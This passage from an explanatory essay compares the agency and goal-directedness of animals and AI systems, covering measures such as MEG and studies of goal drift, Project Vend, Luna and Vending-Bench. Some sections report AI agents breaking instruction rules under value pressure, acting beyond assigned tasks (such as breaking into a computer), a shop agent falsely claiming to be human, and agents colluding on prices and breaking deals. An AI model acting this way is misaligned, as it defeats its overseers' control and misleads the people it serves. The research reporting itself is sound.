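| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, slightly |

For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the difference between the two numbers gives odds of about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. For the one that wandered, the odds are about 98,000 to 1. These odds express how confident we should be that something is an agent, not how much agency it has. The higher odds don't imply that the clumsier triangle had more agency, because a long, difficult journey can provide more evidence than a short one.

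The result also depends on which explanations we allow. In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon, then turned and went to another. The agent explanation was much better than the device explanation if agents could change their goals (30.3 against 64.5), and much worse if they couldn't (92.1). Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective, because it reflects the observer's assumptions and background knowledge.

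### Changing what actions do

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does the same thing as an agent trying to stop the water, so a method that looks only at actual behaviour may wrongly classify the rock as an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue that we should also ask what a system would do in other circumstances. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent under this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

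Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three icy squares. It ends up on the side it chose 75 per cent of the time and slips to the other side 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

> 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it heads left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese should head right. Now suppose the experimenters make the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the opposite side from the one it headed for 75 per cent of the time. Heading right now gives it a 0.30 chance, and heading left gives it 0.70. After enough trials to learn about the change, a mouse that was heading right to get the cheese should start heading left.

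A further experiment could show what the mouse wants for its own sake. The experimenters make the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure made up of such experiments correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system, but only under strong assumptions. One is that every agent always chooses the best policy available, which real mice don't always do. The procedure can also go wrong when agents share a goal. If a robot helping a person has exactly the same goal as that person, the procedure treats them as one agent.

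The test is easier to pass than outcome devaluation, because the mouse may learn from new trials. A model-free program would pass if it could keep learning. An ordinary thermostat would fail, because it would not adapt if someone connected it to a cooler. But Kenton and colleagues point out that its designers would have made it differently if they had known about the cooler, and conclude that the thermostat and its design process together are an agent, although the thermostat alone is not. They say much the same about a program that was trained by reinforcement learning but can no longer learn, though Butlin still counts that program as an agent.

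This test gives a yes or no answer, so it cannot show which of two systems is more goal-directed.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a particular goal than by guessing at random.

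Systems with goals make mistakes, so it would not be enough to predict that the system always makes the best choice. MacDermott and colleagues instead construct a range of imaginary choosers, from hopeless to perfect. For each level of success, they use the chooser that is as random as it can be while still achieving that level. Entropy is a measure of randomness, which explains the name. These choosers assume nothing about the system except its goal and how well it achieves it. The score comes from the chooser that best predicts what the system does:

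> MEG_U(π) = max over m of E_π [ Σ ( ln m(D | I) − ln (1/n) ) ]

- π is the system's policy, given as the probability that it takes each option in each situation.
- U is the *utility function*, which assigns a value to each outcome and so represents the goal.
- D is a decision, I is the information the system has when it makes that decision, and n is the number of options.
- m is one of the imaginary choosers for U, and m(D | I) is the probability it gives to the option that the system took.
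- Σ adds up the results for all the decisions.
- E_π takes the average over what happens when the system follows its policy.
- ln is the natural logarithm, so the score is in units called *nats*.

Suppose a mouse can tell whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The imaginary chooser that predicts this best also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. We can calculate the score as follows:

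1. When the mouse goes towards the cheese, the chooser had given that option a probability of 0.8, and ln 0.8 is −0.22.
2. When the mouse goes the other way, the chooser had given that option a probability of 0.2, and ln 0.2 is −1.61.
3. The average is 0.8 × (−0.22) + 0.2 × (−1.61) = −0.50.
4. Random guessing gives each option a probability of 0.5, and ln 0.5 is −0.69.
5. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats.

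A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets the maximum score of 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time gets only about 28 per cent of the maximum. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

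The measure has some sensible properties. Doubling the value of cheese doesn't change the score, and a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. But its result for the thermostat conflicts with the view of Kenton and colleagues. A thermostat that chooses every minute whether to turn on the heater, and always makes the one choice that keeps the room near the set temperature, should score 0.69 for each decision, as much as a perfect mouse. MEG measures how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour under the conditions we observe. It doesn't show whether the system would adapt if those conditions changed, although we could recalculate it under new conditions.

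MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 40 squares. An agent has to get from one corner to another along the edge of a cliff, while the wind sometimes blows it towards the drop. They first tested policies that made 10 to 90 per cent of their moves at random. The score for the intended goal fell from 2.4 to less than 0.01 as the share of random moves rose.

They then made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four, and calculated the best policy's score for each size. The score fell from 37.8 for one square to 16.8 for three, then rose slightly to 18.9 for four. Reaching a large target is weaker evidence that a system was aiming for it, because more policies would succeed.

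The best policy scored far higher than the policy with 10 per cent random moves, which scored only 2.4. This is probably because the imaginary choosers make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas random moves are as likely beside the cliff as anywhere else.

### When the goal is unknown

An observer may not know what a system is trying to do. For example, a program that recommends videos may be influencing its users' opinions, but nobody knows in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues calculate the score for many possible goals and take the highest. If the only outcomes are getting and not getting cheese, there are just three goals to consider, because the mouse can prefer cheese, prefer no cheese or not care. In CliffWorld, they used a neural network to search through the ways of assigning values to squares.

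When the goal was unknown, the scores stayed between about 32 and 35 regardless of the target's size. The best policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so it looked as if its goal was to reach only those squares. That goal describes its behavior reasonably well, but it isn't the one its designers gave it.

The search may also miss the best explanation. For the one-square target, it found a score of about 34, lower than the 37.8 for the known goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the result as a lower bound.

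Allowing goals about the system's own actions creates a more serious problem. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly that. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think we would learn little by measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. We have to choose some outcome beyond the text, and if we choose the wrong one, a strongly goal-directed system may get a low score.

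The method has practical limits too. Researchers must be able to run different policies in the system's environment, so they cannot calculate the score just by watching an animal in the wild. The calculation may take too long in a complicated environment. And two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores, because that move may take them to different places.

A high score may also be consistent with more than one goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that an AI system with an unwanted goal might still act helpfully because doing so serves that goal.

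### Testing frame-dependence on a thermostat

All three proposals require someone to choose what to include in the model before testing starts. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no measure can avoid such choices. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency into four: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting in pursuit of it. They claim that whether a system meets each condition depends on a *reference frame*, a set of prior commitments about what counts as meeting it. They also think these commitments are arbitrary, so they conclude that a system can be an agent only relative to a frame.

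We can test these claims on a thermostat.

We could draw a thermostat's boundary around the thermometer and switch, or include the boiler, or include the householder who sets the dial. The last system has a goal of its own, because the householder wants to be warm. But these are three different systems, not three views of the same one. Weight isn't relative to an observer just because a lorry weighs more with its load than without it. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say their argument doesn't depend on boundaries alone.

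They say the source of an action depends on which variables we put into a causal model. They take this from Kenton and colleagues, who accept that their procedure can label different things as decisions when the variables change. Suppose a model includes the position of a heating dial but not the householder. The dial moves if the heating becomes more powerful, so the procedure may identify its position as a decision. Once we add the householder, we can see that the decision was hers. The first model was incomplete, so this example doesn't show that the two models are equally good.

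Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. A thermostat adapts each time it turns on the heater if any change in output counts, but it never adapts if the change must be in its rule. The word "adapt" seems ambiguous here, because people who use it differently can still agree that the thermostat's output changes and its rule does not.

The claim about goals is the strongest of the four. Abel and colleagues describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, and point out that we could say its goal is 20 degrees. Turning the dial to 18 would show that the thermostat ignores the dial, but not that it has no goal. We could also say that a system values every outcome equally, which is consistent with anything it does. To rule out such goals, we need another principle, such as preferring simple goals or goals that improve our predictions, and different principles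 can give different answers. For example, the triangle that changed balloons counted as an agent or a device depending on whether agents could change their minds.

So we have to make some choices, at least when we attribute goals, but they need not be arbitrary, and some verdicts about agency may be the same in every reasonable frame. An agent must meet all four conditions, so a system that fails at least one of them in every reasonable frame is not an agent. A rock may be an example. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a precise definition of frames and a formal proof to later work.

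### Whether goals can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples are problems for MEG in particular. If a mouse searches for cheese in a maze that contains none, every path is equally good, so MEG gives its search the same score as aimless wandering, which is 0. But a score of 0 means only that there is no evidence for the goal, and MacDermott and colleagues say that this does not show the goal is absent. Testing the mouse in a maze that does contain cheese would help show whether it has the goal.

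Goal-directedness is harder to measure when there is a second mouse. If the two are competing for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects it to do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. Methods for working out the best strategies exist, but the number of possibilities grows exponentially. This makes goal-directedness hard to calculate in realistic settings, although it can still have a definite value.

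Their most general objection is that no experiment could identify a goal completely. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or simply not to be hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. We could offer it olives, or cheese that it cannot eat until tomorrow, and each experiment would rule out some descriptions of its goal, but others would always remain. This is a good reason to doubt that a goal has one exact description, but we would still learn something about the mouse from how it responds to the olives.

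Looking inside a system may not solve this problem. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They suggest that different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. The experiment is weak evidence about goals in general, because a network that only sorts data points may not have goals at all.

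Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that if we attribute goals because they predict behaviour, as Dennett does, several attributions may be equally good. On their view, a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system. They accept that such scores can be useful in suitable settings, but would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations of many interacting agents. But if Dennett is right that the success of the intentional stance is an objective fact, we can discover how well a model fits a system.

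### Velocity and better frames

Agency could be real even if we have to measure it relative to something. Velocity is real, and it also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. In *DiFrisco and Gawne response*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that agency is a real property of organisms even though it arises from molecular and evolutionary mechanisms, much as phase transitions, such as the freezing of water, are real.

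The comparison with velocity shows that a property can be both frame-dependent and real, but not that agency is one. Physicists have exact rules for converting a velocity from one frame to another, and observers in different frames agree about whether two trains will collide. Nobody has such rules for goal-directedness, and it is unclear what observers in different frames would have to agree on.

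A more promising reply is that some frames predict better than others. If we say that a thermostat aims to keep a room at 20 degrees, we can predict that it will turn on the heater when someone opens a window in winter. In an example from Abel and colleagues, a rock aims to convince everyone that it is a rock. As with Dennett's lectern, we learn nothing new from describing it this way. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible way to choose between frames, but leave open how to justify and formalise such a principle.

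We may not always be able to choose a single frame by its predictive power. An engineer can predict a thermostat's behavior without mentioning a goal, but a visitor who doesn't know how the thermostat works predicts it better by assuming one. Many frames still predict poorly enough to reject, so the choice is not arbitrary.

### What is left of comparison

If a measure depends on a frame, we should at least use the same frame for everything we compare. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agents relative to a chosen level of description and period of time, and makes comparisons only within the same frame.

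MEG scores from a rat's maze and a computer game do not show which system is more goal-directed, because the score also depends on how many decisions a system makes and how many options it has. A mouse that chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 for one decision between two options, but a robot that makes ten separate decisions of this kind equally reliably scores 1.9. Dividing each score by its maximum gives 28 per cent for both. But if the robot had four options each time, only one of them right, and spread its mistakes evenly over the other three, it would get 48 per cent of the maximum while still being right 80 per cent of the time.

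Even when the tasks match, a higher score may not mean more agency. The perfect thermostat scores higher on each decision than the mouse that is right 80 per cent of the time, but only the mouse would adapt if its actions started to have the opposite effects.

It may be better to compare systems by the changes they can adapt to. Researchers could reverse the effects of two actions, make one outcome worthless or block the usual route, and record how each system responds. If one system adapts to every change that another does and to others as well, it is more goal-directed with respect to those changes, and no weighting is needed. The researchers would have to choose the changes fairly and check that each system has the outcome as a current goal and can detect the change, because a rat that has just eaten may ignore a food lever and a program that receives only text cannot respond to a smell.

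## How current AI systems compare with animals

Nobody has put a rat and a language model through the same series of changes and counted how many each could adapt to. For now, we have to compare animals with AI systems using separate experiments on each and fill the gaps with judgement.

This section compares a bumblebee, a rat, a chimpanzee and an adult human, with a bacterium as the simplest living case. The machines are a plain chat model (with no tools and no memory of earlier conversations), an LLM agent of 2026, a driverless car, and MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given their rules.

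Dung argued in 2024 that even bacteria have a little autonomy and efficacy, whereas a language model with nothing added has neither, because it runs only when prompted and somebody else has to act on its text. This is still true of a plain chat model. LLM agents have some efficacy, but the claim that they lack autonomy is still partly right.

### Starting activity unprompted

A bacterium swims and tumbles whether or not anything around it changes, and a bumblebee leaves the nest to look for flowers without anyone sending it, but a chat model responds only when prompted. Van Lier argues in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* that the model does not even produce meaningful text alone, because a user has to supply the right prompt, judge the result and ask for corrections. She concludes that the user and the model write the text together, as parts of a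 "collaborative agent".

An LLM agent needs much less input from its user, because its harness keeps it going from one step to the next. A timer or an incoming email can start it, which seems no less agentic than a rat starting to forage because of hunger or daylight. But an agent that runs all day may still fail to notice that something needs doing.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real and simulated businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and the problem went on for months. Luna recommended dismissal only after the company prompted it to search its memory for policies and consider whether the worker was still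 suitable. In July, an employee who had warned of a half-hour delay opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue".

The evidence comes from one shop, and no human manager ran a similar shop for comparison. Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner, which is plausible but untested.

Agents can also be active without achieving anything. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an office shop with two AI agents, a shopkeeper and its manager. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that staff sometimes woke to find that the two had exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". Nobody had asked for these messages, and they did nothing for the shop. Dung gives no credit for autonomy without a goal, so hours of activity would be a poor measure of autonomy.

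MuZero chooses every move without a prompt, but a person has to start the game. A driverless car makes its own decisions on the road, but the passenger chooses the destination, as Chai and Railton point out.

### Affecting the world unaided

A driverless car has the strongest claim to efficacy among these machines, because it moves people through real traffic. MuZero affects only its games.

LLM agents are in between. In Project Vend, a shopkeeper agent called Claudius found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. It could not make payments itself, and people delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. Luna, an agent that manages a physical store, has more power. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs gave it $100,000, a corporate credit card and two employees to manage. According to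 News Anyway, it chose the stock, advertised jobs and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off. However, Andon Labs formally employs the workers, a second system checks Luna's behaviour against its instructions, and human staff reviewed and carried out a dismissal.

On Dung's scale, this supervision keeps Luna's efficacy low. That seems too strict, because a human manager also relies on employees to fill the shelves, and the owner can overrule her. If that doesn't make her efficacy low, it shouldn't make Luna's low either. A better reason to score Luna below a rat is that Luna needs people for every physical task, even moving a candle from one shelf to another, whereas a rat can get food by itself.

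### Using full ability towards a goal

A system may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it like this:

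> GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result possible with the model's abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if those abilities are poor. A score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, choosing from three, four or five. The blocks were 5 to 10 centimetres high. The model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement contained a random error, typically around a tenth of the block's height. The score took three steps:

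1. The model estimated the height of a single block, with no other task to do. This showed how accurate it could be.
2. A simulation calculated how tall its towers would be if it estimated every block that accurately and chose the best two.
3. The model did the whole task, and the researchers compared its towers with the simulated ones.

Suppose towers built by random choices average 15 centimetres, towers built with full use of the model's ability would average 17, and the model's actual towers average 16.5. Its score is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

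Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. A final task combined measuring, dividing and building.

Everitt and colleagues ran eight models 30 times on each version. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and both scored very highly on the version with errors and interruptions. The models were weakest at gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results but did not make it fully goal-directed.

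These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about the agents of 2026. The method also tests only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, which could compete with careful measuring. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal that balances its goal against saving energy.

Psychologists measure motivation in animals and people with the *progressive ratio task*, in which each reward requires more work than the one before. A rat that presses a lever 200 times for one pellet is more motivated than a rat that gives up after 20. Everitt and colleagues similarly used the number of measurements in the single-block task to gauge models' motivation, since each extra measurement adds less information. This number ranked the models in roughly the same order as the main scores. But some weaker models got stuck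 repeating the same action, so a high number of measurements does not always indicate persistence.

### Keeping a goal over a long run

An agent may start with the right goal and gradually stop pursuing it, which researchers call *goal drift*. In one experiment in *Technical Report*, stock-trading agents received messages that pushed them away from the goal in their instructions and towards a competing one. For example, an agent might read that a rival fund was doing better, or get an email from an unhappy investor. No message directly told an agent to change its goal.

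The drift score is the fall in the share of available money that the agent invests in line with its goal. If it invests 80 per cent that way without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure, the score is 0.2. The experiment tested four models from 2024, with 20 runs in each setting. When the instructions simply told the agents to maximise profit, their average scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the goal was to minimise emissions, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. All four drifted less when the instructions added that this was their "one and only goal". With that wording, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

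*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, mostly from 2025. Over 30 rounds of trading, all of them showed practically no drift except GPT-4o mini, an older model included for comparison. But many did worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had traded for 30 rounds and drifted, with the whole record in their input. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both resisted the pressure before, continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the goal.

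In another experiment, Menon and colleagues let an agent pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote its instructions to make reducing emissions its goal, without mentioning the change in the conversation. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting usually switched to reducing emissions, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

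The agent kept pursuing profit after its goal changed, which looks like a habit. But its new instructions contradicted everything it had done so far, so it may have been unclear whether to follow them or keep doing what it had been doing. A new employee might also carry on as before if she found that someone had secretly rewritten her job description.

Some apparent drift may come from other goals that a model acquired in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents increasingly broke the rules in their instructions when pressured with appeals to values such as security or privacy. GPT-5 mini moved most strongly towards such values, while Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from privacy. An agent that breaks a rule to make a program more secure may be steadily pursuing a goal other than the one in its instructions.

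This makes it hard to compare goal drift with anything in animals. The ravens that passed up a small treat to save a token also resisted a competing attraction, but nobody had given them their goal. If a rat stops looking for food and goes to a mate, we would normally say that it now wants something else, not that it has drifted. Even for AI systems alone, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that testers lack a general criterion for whether a system has kept its goal, and that the proposed measures are early and not standardised.

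In 2026, developers reported several cases of agents acting beyond their assigned tasks. These cases alone do not show that the agents had goals of their own. An agent may break into a computer because this helps it finish its task, just as a courier may drive through a red light to deliver a parcel on time. It would be better evidence of a separate goal if the agent kept doing such things when they no longer helped, and did so across unrelated tasks. Researchers could test this by making the forbidden step useless and seeing whether the agent still takes it. Even a positive result would not satisfy those who think an agent's own goals must arise from self-maintenance.

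### Planning and running a business

MuZero plans with a learned model of the game. Before a move in chess, it simulates hundreds of continuations and favours the moves that lead to good positions. No animal is known to search so many possibilities, but MuZero can do this only in the games it has learned. Scrub jays look ahead in the physical world when they store food for the next morning, if the planning explanation of this behaviour is right.

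Vending-Bench 2, another Andon Labs project, is the closest thing to a long-term planning test for LLM agents. An agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it must manage stock, set prices, negotiate with suppliers who may be dishonest, and deal with late deliveries and refund demands. It processes many millions of tokens of text. The agent's score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

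GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with $15,515. Claude Opus 5 is second with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 third with $10,937, but their order means little because the stated margin for Opus 5 is about $2,100 either way. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, about four times as much as Astra, though this figure doesn't come from a person playing the game.

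Money is also an indirect measure of planning, because an agent can end the year poor through bad planning, bad negotiation or trusting a dishonest supplier. Conflicts with rivals make the results even harder to interpret. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that, in a version where three agents ran competing machines and could email one another, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. This may have been a good plan, but it is a poor example of joint commitment.

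Project Vend tested similar abilities by having an AI agent, Claudius, run a real shop. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the instructions, which told Claudius to "generate profits". In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let customers talk it into selling metal cubes at a loss. In the second phase, it had better tools and ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. By the end, it rarely had a week with a loss.

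One of the most useful changes was to make Claudius follow a procedure that required it to research prices and delivery dates before quoting them. Claudius could also always see what it had paid for each item. The agent that Anthropic appointed as its manager helped little. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the manager approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' mistakes came from their training to be helpful.

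It is therefore hard to say how much of the planning the model does. A procedure in the harness can make up for the model's poor foresight. That procedure counts as part of what the whole system can do, but crediting it to the model would be misleading. Other tests relevant to planning, such as METR's estimates of how long a task a model can complete and the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, have no animal version.

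### Learning during life

Olli Loukola and colleagues (2017), in *Bumblebees Show Cognitive Flexibility by Improving on an Observed Complex Behavior*, gave bees a task that wild bees never face. A bee had to roll a small ball to the centre of a platform to get sugar water. In the main experiment:

1. The platform had three balls at different distances from the centre. The experimenters had fixed the two nearer ones in place, so a trained bee could move only the furthest.
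2. An untrained bee watched the trained bee do this three times.
3. The untrained bee then had its turn, with all three balls free to move.

After three demonstrations in which only the furthest ball moved, the observers usually rolled the nearest one, even when it was black instead of yellow. Bees that had watched a hidden magnet move the ball did less well, and those that had seen no demonstration did worst. So the observers learned from the other bee, but found a better solution instead of simply copying its path. They may have understood that the ball had to reach the centre, or they may have learned something simpler, such as that balls are worth moving, and then preferred the shortest trip.

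Like animals, MuZero can find better methods than the ones it started with, but it needs far more practice, and it stops learning when its developers end its training. A language model's weights also stay fixed while people use it. It can still learn from examples in its input, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing role for this kind of learning. A plain chat model keeps nothing when the conversation ends, which is one reason Dung thought such a system could not plan far ahead. An LLM agent doesn't have this limit, because it can save notes and read them weeks later.

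An AI system may not use the information it has saved. Luna's attendance policy was still in its memory, but Luna did not consult it until someone told it to look. A rat that has learned what a lever does remembers this when it sees the lever, without having to search for the information.

### Assessing one's own reasons

Some monkeys decline memory tests when they are likely to fail, and chimpanzees look again when new evidence conflicts with their choice. No similar behavior is known in bacteria, and MuZero, a game-playing AI system, cannot evaluate whether winning is worthwhile.

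LLM agents can at least respond to criticism in words. The agent Claudius and its manager, also an agent, were about to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. When an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, the manager withdrew the plan, citing the law. But neither agent had raised the problem itself. Claudius also accepted without evidence a claim that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the manager, and then announced that an employee had become the real chief executive.

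The Gemini model failed in a different way. It correctly criticized its own plan, writing that it should measure more often, but then did not do so. People often do this too, but in a language model such cases add to the doubt about whether its written reasons control its actions.

### What makes the comparison unfair

The Animal-AI environment tests machines on tasks that come from experiments on animals. In a simulated arena, a program has to reach food, sometimes by going around a barrier, remembering where the food disappeared or pushing an object out of the way. For a 2019 competition, entrants knew what kinds of objects would appear but did not see the tests in advance.

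*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris et al., 2022) compared children aged six to ten with the best programs on some of the tasks. Both groups did about equally well at simple navigation and badly at using tools, but the children did better when they had to take a detour or keep track of hidden food. *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf et al., 2024) tested language models that can process images. The models could complete some of the tasks without special training, but the children still did better. Current models may do better.

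Even in this comparison, the animals were not tested in the arena. A rat that solves a detour uses whiskers, smell and a body it has moved all its life, while a language model in the arena receives pictures and has to give commands to move. If the model fails, it may lack a sense of where hidden things are, or it may just be bad at steering. We would not call a rat forgetful for ignoring a lever in the dark, and an LLM agent can similarly fail because of its harness. Claudius, for example, sold goods at a loss partly because it could not easily see what they had cost.

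Other differences favour the machines. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including business plans, explanations of why people act and descriptions of famous animal experiments. A model might recommend storing pine nuts in the room without breakfast because it has read about scrub jays. Developers can also train models to do well on the benchmarks they know their rivals use, while jays are not bred to pass planning tests. To reduce these advantages, researchers can invent new tasks and change their details, as the experimenters did when they gave the bees a black ball.

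Many tests suit only animals or only AI systems. A rat cannot read the instructions for Vending-Bench, so its inability to run the business is not evidence about whether rats plan. The devaluation test, in which an experimenter makes a rat dislike sugar by making it ill, cannot be run on a chat model in that form. The experimenter can instead tell an agent that copper is now useless, but the agent then has to understand a message, which the rat did not have to do. When a test needs this much adapting, failure is weaker evidence than success, because there are more ways to fail that are unrelated to the ability being tested.

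### The comparison in a table

In the table, M marks entries based on an experiment or a direct record of behaviour, and J marks entries based mainly on judgement. The ratings "low", "medium" and "high" are judgements even in entries marked M, because there is no common scale.

Under the partial ordering, which uses no weights, an LLM agent has more agency than a plain chat model built on the same model. The ordering does not rank the LLM agent against the bumblebee, because the agent plans better but the bee is better at starting activity, acting without help and learning.

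| System | Starts unprompted | Affects the world unaided | Holds a goal under disturbance | Plans | Learns during life | Assesses its own reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bacterium | High (M) | High, on a tiny scale (M) | Low (M) | None (J) | None (J) | None (J) |
| Bumblebee | High (M) | High (M) | Medium (J) | Low (J) | High (M) | Unclear (J) |
| Rat | High (M) | High (M) | Medium (J) | Low (J) | High (M) | Unclear (J) |
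| Chimpanzee | High (M) | High (M) | High (J) | Medium (J) | High (M) | Low (M) |
| Adult human | High (M) | High (M) | High (M) | High (M) | High (M) | High (J) |
| Plain chat model | None (M) | None (M) | Low (J) | Medium, in words only (J) | Low, within one conversation (M) | Unclear (J) |
| MuZero | Low, within a game (M) | Low, within a game (M) | High, within a game (J) | High, within a game (M) | None after training (M) | None (J) |
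| LLM agent of 2026 | Low (J) | Medium (M) | Medium (M) | Medium (M) | Low, mostly through notes (J) | Unclear (J) |
| Driverless car | Low (J) | High (M) | High, within a journey (J) | Medium (J) | Low (J) | None (J) |

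## Ways to increase agency in artificial systems

An LLM agent can run on the same language model as a plain chat model and still have more agency because of its harness, the software around the model. The harness is the easiest part for engineers to change, but they can also train a model on longer tasks, reward a system for learning or for keeping its options open, or give it something like a body with needs. Each method increases some components of agency but not others.

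### Loop, tools and memory

Tools increase a language model's efficacy without changing the model itself. A model without tools can write a letter asking a supplier for a refund, but somebody else has to send it. If the harness includes an email account, the model can send the letter itself. An engineer can remove this efficacy by closing the account.

Memory increases persistence, the ability to keep working towards a goal over many steps. Some of the best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games. The player gets no instructions, so it has to work out what the controls do, which object it is moving and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities the games require: exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting a goal, and planning a route to it while correcting mistakes.

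The scoring rewards players that learn from few attempts. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the score for a completed level depends on the square of the player's efficiency compared with people's:

> level score = (actions people typically need / actions the player used)²

A system can score at most 115 per cent on a level. If people typically need 20 actions and the system uses 40, it gets 25 per cent. A system that tries everything until something works will score badly even if it wins. Thinking does not lower the score, because only moves in the game count.

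In September 2026, ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Under the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. Under the Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and when the conversation grew long, the software condensed it instead of cutting it off. The results for some of the settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts, were:

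| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning under the Standard harness. On the games it solved in both setups, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter.

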